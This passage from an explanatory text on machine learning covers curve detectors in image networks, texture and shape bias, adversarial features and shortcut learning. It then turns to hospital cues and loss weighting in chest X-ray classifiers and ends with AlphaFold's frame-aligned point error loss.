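In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested whether the ten units in this family respond to curves. Drawings of curves raised the units' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above average, and colour and brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one detector, that detector's activation fell and the next one's rose. One researcher also sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated a particular unit. The images that activated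 it strongly contained clear curves, but weaker activations were harder to interpret. By a conservative estimate, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total activation. Many of the other images contained faint curves that the researcher had missed.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues further tested their account of the algorithm by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand to implement it. Its units responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations much as the trained units did. This is strong evidence that the account captures the main mechanism, though the trained network also contains many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

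The network learned to detect curves because doing so helped it predict labels such as "clock" or "tabby cat", even though the loss has no term for curves. Cammarata and colleagues write that "somehow curve detectors fell out of gradient descent". Olah and colleagues saw similar units in three other networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet) but describe this evidence as anecdotal.

Later work has refined this account of the family. The ten units leave gaps in the range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) searched for meaningful combinations of units instead of examining units one at a time, and found additional detectors that fill gaps of this kind. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the separate detectors as fragments of one continuous representation, in which a curve's orientation corresponds to a position on a circle. The modular addition network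 represented numbers in much the same way.

Later units detect object parts by combining earlier features. The network has one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for those that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way. The weights also depend on position, so a unit for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. A car unit has positive weights for windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom.

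But in the next layer, the network spreads the car information over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units, because cars and dogs rarely appear together and later layers can still separate them. It also makes the network much harder to interpret. For example, one unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings.

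### Texture against shape

A network can use circuits of this kind to detect curves and wheels and still base most of its answers on something other than shape, just as a probe can find information that a network does not use.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures in which shape and texture indicate different classes. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories, using only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then used style transfer to give the object in one picture the texture of another, producing 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent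 for the cat image, and no kind of cat was among its three most probable classes.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Matched the shape | Matched the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
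| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors. Its answers on these images matched the texture more than twice as often as the shape.

One possible reason is that small patches are enough to lower the loss on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that combine evidence from many small patches but cannot use how the patches are arranged. With patches of only 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its five most probable answers for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50.

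The researchers then changed the training data so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. In Stylized-ImageNet, every photograph keeps its label and overall shapes but takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. The BagNet with the smallest patches reached only 10.0 per cent accuracy on these images, while a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0 per cent. The same ResNet-50 matched the shape in 81 per cent of its counted answers on the cue-conflict images, up from 22 per cent. The architecture and the form of the loss had not changed, so the preference for texture came at least partly from the photographs.

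Learning to use shape had some practical benefits. A ResNet-50 trained on both collections and then fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard version (76.7 against 76.1 per cent). Networks trained on stylised images also coped better with most kinds of distortion, though not with blurring.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test for several reasons. The texture images also contained colour and pieces of shape, so an answer that matched the "texture" may have depended on either. Style transfer applied texture to the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the image than shape did. People answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

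Their own experiment used 800 photographs from 16 categories, with no conflicting cues. They weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the patches. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task.

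| Share of accuracy that remained | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
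| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, a vision transformer applies attention to patches of an image, and CLIP learned from images with captions. Disrupting local shape did the most damage in all of these systems. The damage was smaller in several newer architectures, and CLIP came closest to people, but EfficientNet, also fairly recent, was as vulnerable as the older ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for texture and that the older ones depend heavily on local shape.

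### Why the two tests disagree

The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when cues disagree, while the suppression test measures how accurately it classifies images when a cue is removed. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence, giving a class 3 points if its texture is present and 2 points if its shape is present. An image of a cat with elephant skin scores 3 for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the classifier always follows the texture on such images. A photograph of a cat with the texture removed scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for everything else, so the classifier is always right without texture. Both results are correct, even though the classifier seems to depend entirely on texture in the first test and not to need it in the second.

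The two studies also use "shape" and "texture" to mean different things. A patch of elephant skin contains folds and short contours, which Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. A network that relies on these contours would be classed as relying on texture in the first test and on local shape in the second.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the cue-conflict test. Many of the images do not show both cues clearly. When 88 people tried to name the textures, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The shape-bias score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent.

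They also criticise the test for considering only a few of the 1,000 classes, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Convolutional networks recognised an average of 4 per cent of shapes and 21 per cent of textures with all classes available, compared with 20 per cent of shapes and 30 per cent of textures with the restricted list. The restriction therefore made these networks look less dependent on texture, so it cannot explain the texture preference that Geirhos and colleagues reported.

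Kim and colleagues propose a benchmark that shows shape and texture in separate pictures and measures how high the network ranks the correct class among all 1,000. On this measure, texture accounts for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 under cue conflict. The new figure does not show which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted, because they never conflict in these pictures. The benchmark also uses different classes for each cue, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture. The result is good evidence that the network can use both cues, but weaker evidence about how it weighs them in an ordinary photograph.

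The suppression test does not reduce all cues equally. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18 per cent of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between patches. The falls to 28 per cent for local shape and to 80 per cent for texture are therefore not directly comparable. The comparison between people and networks is safer because both saw the same pictures. In that comparison, the older ResNet-50 was far more sensitive to shuffled patches than people were.

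According to both studies, the architecture does not determine which cues a network uses. In one, training on stylised photographs shifted ResNet-50 from relying on texture to relying on shape. In the other, a modern training recipe more than doubled its accuracy on finely shuffled pictures. The task also affects which cues a network uses, and a cue that would be a shortcut in one task may be what designers want in another. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, where a class such as farmland has a characteristic surface but no fixed outline, the networks depended more on texture. Networks trained on several kinds of medical image depended more on colour.

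### Invisible patterns that predict the label

Besides texture, image classifiers respond to patterns that people cannot see. This makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with a tiny change chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that this vulnerability follows from the training objective, though many researchers had regarded it as a malfunction.

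They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the most damaging small change δ that an attacker can make:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose one measurement of a photograph is 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, and another is 0.1 for every dog and −0.1 for every cat. Both predict the label perfectly. If an invisible change to the photograph can shift either measurement by 0.3, it can lower a dog's first measurement to 0.7, which still indicates a dog, but its second to −0.2, which indicates a cat. The ordinary loss does not penalise reliance on the second measurement, because the training photographs contain no such changes.

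Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain features of this second kind. For each photograph in the training set, they picked a different class and changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network assigned the picture to that class. They then gave the picture the new label, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat" although a person would still plainly see a dog. They trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

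| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The last row is the most informative. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will label the dogs in the test set as cats. Learning visible features therefore lowers its score, so anything useful it learned must have come from the invisible changes. These patterns come from the photographs themselves, and a network that uses them is doing what the objective rewards.

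The main objection is that this does not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist. Their experiment shows that invisible predictive patterns are common in standard data sets and that networks learn them, but it does not measure what share of adversarial examples depends on them.

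A second objection applies to the random version of the experiment. Gabriel Goh showed that the small changes also carry a little visible information about the new class, and that a network can get some accuracy from this. This small effect cannot explain the last row of the table, where the visible features match the wrong class.

If the patterns are useful to the network, more data of the same kind will not remove them. Adversarial training changes the objective instead. For each training example, it uses the largest loss that any permitted change to the image can produce:

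L(θ) = E[max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ)]

Relying on a feature that a tiny change can reverse now raises the loss. The designers have to choose which changes count as tiny, which adds a human judgement that the labels did not contain.

### When shortcuts form and which cues they use

One question about how networks pick up such cues is whether early training matters more than late training. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid an artificial texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often the texture matched the class. They then tested the networks on pictures whose texture indicated a wrong class.

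When the texture had matched only by chance, in 10 per cent of training pictures, the networks named the object correctly in 30.5 per cent of these tests and followed the texture in 6.8 per cent. When it had matched in 75 per cent, they named the object in 8.8 per cent and followed the texture in 74.7 per cent. The networks trained with chance matches lost their advantage after a single further pass through data in which the texture was a reliable cue, and then followed the texture in 82.7 per cent of cases. The textures were artificial and the networks fairly weak, so the figures may not carry over to natural shortcuts. But they suggest that developers who fine-tune a robust network need to check the new data for shortcuts as well.

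Blurring the pictures did not help. In a related test, Park and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the representations of already trained networks. When the pictures were degraded but the texture still predicted the class perfectly, the classifiers identified the object in only 5.6 per cent of conflicting pictures, compared with 56.9 per cent when the pictures were clear and the texture matched only by chance.

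A shortcut can also lower accuracy on ordinary test images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where fine patterns carry most of the information, including classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They split each image into frequencies, from low (gradual changes, such as shading) to high (fine detail). The networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, although the higher ones predicted the classes better.

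Removing the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent on images of the same kind. On images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, the gain was up to 40 per cent. On CIFAR-10, where the overall form of an object matters more, the gain was only 0.6 per cent. A network that used the most predictive features available would not show this pattern. Şirin and colleagues attribute this pattern to gradient descent's tendency to find simpler solutions. They cite a proof for a small network in which the updates for a simple feature all point the same way and add up, while those for a complex feature vary from example to example and partly cancel.

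Some shortcuts come from how a picture was taken and processed rather than from the scene it shows. Image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into representations for other systems to use, register which camera took a picture and how software compressed it. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why, suspecting that these traces help to predict the label. In a large collection of captioned images from the web, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

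To test this, they recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 JPEG settings, assigning one setting to each class and varying how often the photographs in that class received it. The stronger the link between setting and class, the better a simple classifier could read the JPEG setting from the network's representation. Other traces, such as resizing and the make of camera, also became easier to read, although the researchers had not linked them to the classes. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs compressed in the same way as the training set.

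The researchers found a similar effect with natural camera data. They trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images in which the link between camera settings and subject was weak, average or strong. The network trained with the strongest link was the most easily misled by camera differences and the worst at recognising what the pictures showed. In a separate experiment on ordinary ImageNet photographs, randomly changing the colours, blurring the pictures and converting some to greyscale during training greatly reduced the networks' sensitivity to both compression and camera.

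## Chest X-rays: hospital cues and the cost of different errors

Networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays are image classifiers, and their labels usually come from software that searches radiologists' written reports. Knowing which hospital took an X-ray can help predict its label, which gives the network a shortcut. Cross-entropy also does not reflect that missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

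### A classifier that recognises the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396 and an Indiana network 3,807. The researchers trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and test images.

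The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
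| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Networks trained on images from either NIH or Mount Sinai did worse on images from the other. They also scored lower on images from Indiana, but the drop was not statistically significant. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real decline. The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, far above its score on either hospital's images alone.

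The mixed score is so high because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed set.

Cross-entropy also rewards a network for recognising the hospital. Across the two hospitals, 10.3 per cent of the images are labelled as pneumonia. A network that predicts this probability for every image has a loss of about 0.33. If it instead predicts 34.2 per cent for images from Mount Sinai and 1.2 per cent for those from NIH, the loss falls by a third, to about 0.22, without the network learning anything about pneumonia.

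Neural networks can also recognise the hospital easily. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

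Similar cues exist within a single hospital. Another network distinguished X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent, against 32.8 per cent in the emergency department).

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem by drawing five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate at 5 per cent but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

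| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals mixed | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal rates, knowing the hospital did not lower the loss, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the mixed set. As the rates diverged, the mixed score rose and the Indiana score fell. The rise is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The evidence that this harmed their performance elsewhere is weaker, because the margins of error for Indiana are wide and overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three. Pooling the hospitals' data did, however, clearly make the internal test a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

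Part of the difference in rates came from the labels, because the Mount Sinai software counted a case whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. The hospital cue therefore partly predicted how a hospital labels its images, which lowers the loss just as well as predicting disease.

### Whether the problem persists

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven convolutional architectures on each of four public datasets: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, ChestX-ray14 from NIH and PadChest from Spain. They tested each trained model on all four. The table gives the AUC for one architecture, DenseNet161, averaged over six labels that include pneumonia.

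| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Many of the scores on outside collections were close to chance. The drops in score depended more on the pair of collections than on the architecture, and some were small. A ResNet101 trained on ChestX-ray14 scored 0.895 on PadChest, compared with 0.913 on ChestX-ray14 itself. Shortcuts are unlikely to explain all of the decline, because the collections define and extract their labels differently. Rafferty and Rajan had to treat "lung lesion" in two of them as equivalent to "mass" or "nodule" in the others.

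The cue is still there. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) tested whether a network could name which of the same four collections an X-ray came from. The network scored about 99 per cent even when the researchers cropped the images to the lungs and blacked out the corners where markers appear. Showing only lung and heart tissue made almost no difference. Shuffling all the pixels, which destroys every shape and texture but keeps the range of greys, reduced the score to about 60 per cent, still well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Hiding the markers therefore does not remove the cue. The experiment does not show how much a network trained to diagnose disease would rely on these differences.

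Testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut that exists everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. It would then do well at any hospital that treats its patients this way, yet might miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The researchers' own test of MedCLIP, a newer system that learned from X-rays and medical reports, found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. However, the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung were unreliable. The researchers inspected five of these patients' images and found unlabelled drains in three.

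### Putting a price on a missed case

Plain cross-entropy is lowest when a network reports the true probability of pneumonia. Such a network is calibrated, which means that among patients it gives a 10 per cent probability, one in ten has the disease. Even if the network used only signs of disease, doctors would still have to decide how high the probability must be before they act.

Developers often build the answer into training by multiplying the loss on pneumonia cases by a weight w. If the network reports q for patients whose true probability is p, the average loss is

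−wp log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Setting the slope with respect to q to zero gives wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so the best report is

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and w = 9, this is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5. The network therefore outputs 0.5 for patients of whom only one in ten is ill. Reading that output as a probability would overstate the risk, but the formula p = q/(q + w(1 − q)) recovers the true value.

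The alternative is to train on the plain loss and account for the unequal harm of errors afterwards, when choosing the cut-off. Suppose a missed case is w times as harmful as a false alarm. If a patient has probability p of disease, the expected harm is wp for sending them home and 1 − p for raising the alarm. Raising the alarm is therefore less harmful on average when p is above 1/(1 + w), or 10 per cent for w = 9. With that weighting, a weighted network with a cut-off of 0.5 flags the same patients as a plain network with a cut-off of 0.1, provided that both have learned equally well.

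### How weighting can weaken learning

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Misaligned by Design* that the two networks do not learn equally well. In their account, a classifier has to learn how probable each diagnosis is and choose what to report given that probability. Weighting sets the right incentive for choosing, but it can weaken the incentive to learn, which is how much the loss falls when the network extracts more information from the image.

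Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a sign in the X-ray divides the group into two equal halves with risks of 30 and 70 per cent. Under plain cross-entropy, using the sign lowers the average loss by 0.082, from 0.693 to 0.611. Now suppose the loss is weighted by 1.98 for patients with pneumonia and 0.02 for those without, a ratio of 99 to 1, so that always reporting a probability of 0.5 gives the same average loss as before. Without the sign, the best probability to report for every patient is 0.990. With it, the best probabilities for the two halves are nearly the same, at 0.977 and 0.996. Using the sign therefore lowers the weighted loss by only 0.003, about a twenty-fifth of the reduction under plain cross-entropy.

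In this example, the effect reverses when the risk is below 1 per cent, where weighting increases the gain from telling patients apart. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive can be stronger at extreme probabilities, so we cannot tell from the theory alone which method is better for a rare disease.

The researchers compared the methods on 91,324 images from ChestX-ray14, each with a single label. About 0.3 per cent showed pneumonia. They trained one set of DenseNet-121 networks with a weight of 99 on a chosen disease. They trained another set on the plain loss, then multiplied each predicted probability by the weight of its class and rescaled the results to add up to 1. They judged both sets by the weighted loss and by a utility score that credits each correct diagnosis in proportion to its weight. The figures are averages over five runs.

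| Disease with extra weight | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: weights afterwards | Utility: weights in training | Utility: weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower weighted loss for every disease than training on the weighted loss itself. It also did better on two collections of everyday photographs. Without this adjustment, the plain networks' probabilities did worse than weighted training.

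The advantage in actual diagnoses was smaller, and it disappeared for two of the four diseases. Caplin, Martin and Marx had earlier found only small effects in a network that just had to decide whether pneumonia was present. The figures also use each run's best result on the test images, which overstates how well both methods perform.

Weighting hurt performance, but weaker incentives may not have been the cause. Noisy updates could also explain the result. The networks trained on batches of 16 images, so only about one batch in twenty contained a case of pneumonia, and that single image dominated the update.

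### When to build the costs into training

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) asks when each method is better. If learning were unconstrained, both would lead to the same decisions. In practice, limited data, limited capacity and regularisation make fine distinctions hard to learn. If weighting also reduces the benefit of learning them, the network learns fewer, and its estimates move closer to the average.

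Suppose a plain network divides patients into two equal groups with risks of 4 and 12 per cent. A missed case costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, so doctors should treat anyone with a risk above 10 per cent. Treating the second group gives an average cost of 0.62 per patient. A weighted network that separates patients less well might produce groups with risks of 7 and 9 per cent. Neither group reaches the cut-off, so nobody is treated and the average cost is 0.72. Moving the cut-off does not help, because the weighted network has mixed patients whom the plain network separated.

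Gans proves that, under certain conditions, unweighted training is at least as good as weighted training for every decision that depends on a yes-or-no outcome. A hospital can then change its cut-off when its priorities change, without training a new network. The central condition is that weighting reduces the value of information at every level of risk. For weighted cross-entropy, this is certain only if neither weight is greater than 1. Weights of 1.98 and 0.02 do not meet this requirement, which is why the earlier example reverses at low risks. Where the condition fails, weighted training may produce the more informative network.

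Building the costs of different errors into training can also be better when people find probabilities hard to use. Gans cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system, but often overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. A cruder output may do more good if doctors are more likely to use it. But this argument applies only if doctors must use the network's output unchanged. If developers can turn the probabilities into risk bands or a plain recommendation, they can often make the system easier to use without giving up what the network has learned.

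### Probabilities at a new hospital

Weighting errors by their harm after training works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated where doctors use them. A good AUC does not guarantee calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every probability, for example, leaves the AUC unchanged. The classifiers that Pedersen and colleagues trained on MedCLIP's representations had AUCs between 0.839 and 0.905, but all were poorly calibrated.

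Rebalancing the training data can also harm calibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that, in models built from decision trees, changing the mix of examples to correct for a rare class made calibration significantly worse, while weighting the classes barely affected it. One recalibration step after training corrected this.

A cut-off chosen on one hospital's images can work poorly on another's. With cut-offs Rafferty and Rajan chose on ChestX-ray14, their DenseNet161 correctly cleared 88 per cent of the images in that dataset without the disease in question, averaged over the six labels. With the same cut-offs on CheXpert, it correctly cleared only 34 per cent.

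The weighting formula can correct the probabilities if only the disease rate differs between hospitals. The weight w is the odds of disease at the new hospital divided by the odds at the old one. Moving from Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2 per cent to NIH's 1.2 per cent gives w = 0.023, so a reported probability of 50 per cent becomes about 2.3 per cent. This correction assumes that healthy and diseased lungs produce the same kinds of image at both hospitals. Differences in scanners and image processing make that doubtful, so developers still need labelled X-rays from the new hospital to check the result.

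## Protein folding: what AlphaFold is trained to minimise

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds that have the same backbone but different side chains. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, its sequence, and call each link a residue. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, a series of neural networks from the company DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence. It has to place thousands of atoms in space rather than choose one answer from a list, as an image classifier does, so its loss has to measure how far one shape is from another.

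The correct answers come from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures that researchers have determined by experiment, often with months or years of work on a single protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports known structures for around 100,000 different proteins, compared with billions of known sequences.

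A protein has too many possible shapes to try them all. If each residue could take only three positions, a chain of 100 residues would have 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Simulating the physical forces takes too much computation even for proteins of moderate size. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) explains step by step how AlphaFold uses traces of evolution instead. A multiple sequence alignment lists related proteins from different species one above the other, with matching residues in the same column. Residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together, because a mutation in one favours a compensating mutation in the other. Suppose position 12 is positively charged and position 57 negatively charged in half of the sequences, and the charges are reversed in the rest. This suggests that the two residues are close together in the folded protein, although 44 others separate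 them along the chain.

### From distances to coordinates

The first AlphaFold worked in two stages. A network predicted how far apart each pair of residues was, as a probability distribution over distances. A separate optimiser then rotated the bonds of a model chain, by gradient descent, until its distances fitted the predictions. Quinn, who writes a blog on the subject, points out that an error in the final structure did not pass back through the optimiser to the network. The loss covered only the distances, and distances that are each nearly right may not fit together. If the network puts three residues 4, 4 and 10 Å apart, for example, no arrangement in space satisfies all three predictions. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.)

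AlphaFold 2 outputs the coordinates directly. A large stack of layers first processes the alignment and builds a representation of every pair of residues. A structure module then gives each residue a position and an orientation, starting with all the residues at the same point and updating them eight times. Because every step is differentiable, backpropagation can carry an error in an atom's position back to the layers that process the alignment.

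### Frame-aligned point error

Comparing raw coordinates would make a poor loss, because a perfect structure would have a large error if the network had merely turned it by 90 degrees. AlphaFold 2's main loss, frame-aligned point error (FAPE), avoids this by comparing the structures from the position of one residue at a time. Each residue has a frame, a set of axes attached to three of its backbone atoms. The calculation lays the predicted structure over the true one so that the two frames of residue i coincide, and measures how far each atom j is from its true position. It does this for every residue, caps each distance at 10 Å and takes the average:

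FAPE = (1/10) × mean over i and j of min(10, ‖Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ − Tᵢ*⁻¹xⱼ*‖)

Here Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ is the position of atom j in the coordinate frame of residue i, and the stars mark values from the experimental structure. Dividing by 10 gives a loss between 0 and 1. Moving or turning the whole prediction shifts its frames and atoms together, so the loss stays the same.

The cap limits the influence of badly misplaced parts. Suppose a protein has two equal halves, and the network predicts each half perfectly but puts one 30 Å from where it belongs. From any residue, the atoms in the same half have no error and the atoms in the other half have the maximum error, so the loss is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the displacement were 15 Å, so the loss has no slope that would bring the halves together. Hayduk notes that training removes the cap on the backbone error in 10 per cent of batches, and this restores a slope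 in such cases.

FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which a loss based only on distances cannot do. Suppose a residue's three backbone atoms lie in the plane z = 0 of its own axes, and another atom is at (1, 2, 3). If the predicted structure is the molecule reflected in that plane, the backbone atoms and axes are unchanged, but the other atom is at (1, 2, −3). Every distance in the molecule is the same, so a distance loss is zero. With the frames aligned, however, the atom is 6 Å from its true position and contributes 0.6 to the average. Jumper and colleagues describe FAPE as the main source of AlphaFold 2's handedness.

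### The other terms in the loss

The full objective adds several other terms to the FAPE of the final structure.

| Term | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate structures | FAPE of the backbone after each of the eight updates | Make each update improve the structure |
| Torsion angles | Errors in rotation around bonds | Place the side chains and backbone correctly |
| Distances | Cross-entropy on the distance between each pair of residues, in 64 bins | Make the pair representation carry distances before the structure module runs |
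| Masked alignment | Cross-entropy on hidden letters in the alignment | Encourage the network to learn how related sequences vary |
| Confidence | Cross-entropy on the accuracy of each residue's position, in 50 bins | Show users which parts are reliable |
| Resolved atoms | Cross-entropy on whether the experiment located each atom | Distinguish atoms missing from the data from atoms that do not exist |
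| Violations | Impossible bond lengths and angles, and overlapping atoms | Make the structure chemically plausible |

The last two apply only during fine-tuning. In the weighting Hayduk takes from the paper's supplement, the intermediate structures and torsion angles each have a weight of 0.5, and the violations have a weight of 1. These weights alone do not determine how much each term affects training, because the terms have different scales.

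Torsion angles of 179° and −179° are only 2° apart but differ by 358 as numbers. The network therefore outputs a sine and a cosine for each angle, much as the modular addition network placed its numbers on a circle. An extra loss term, with a weight of 0.01, keeps each raw pair of outputs close to length 1.

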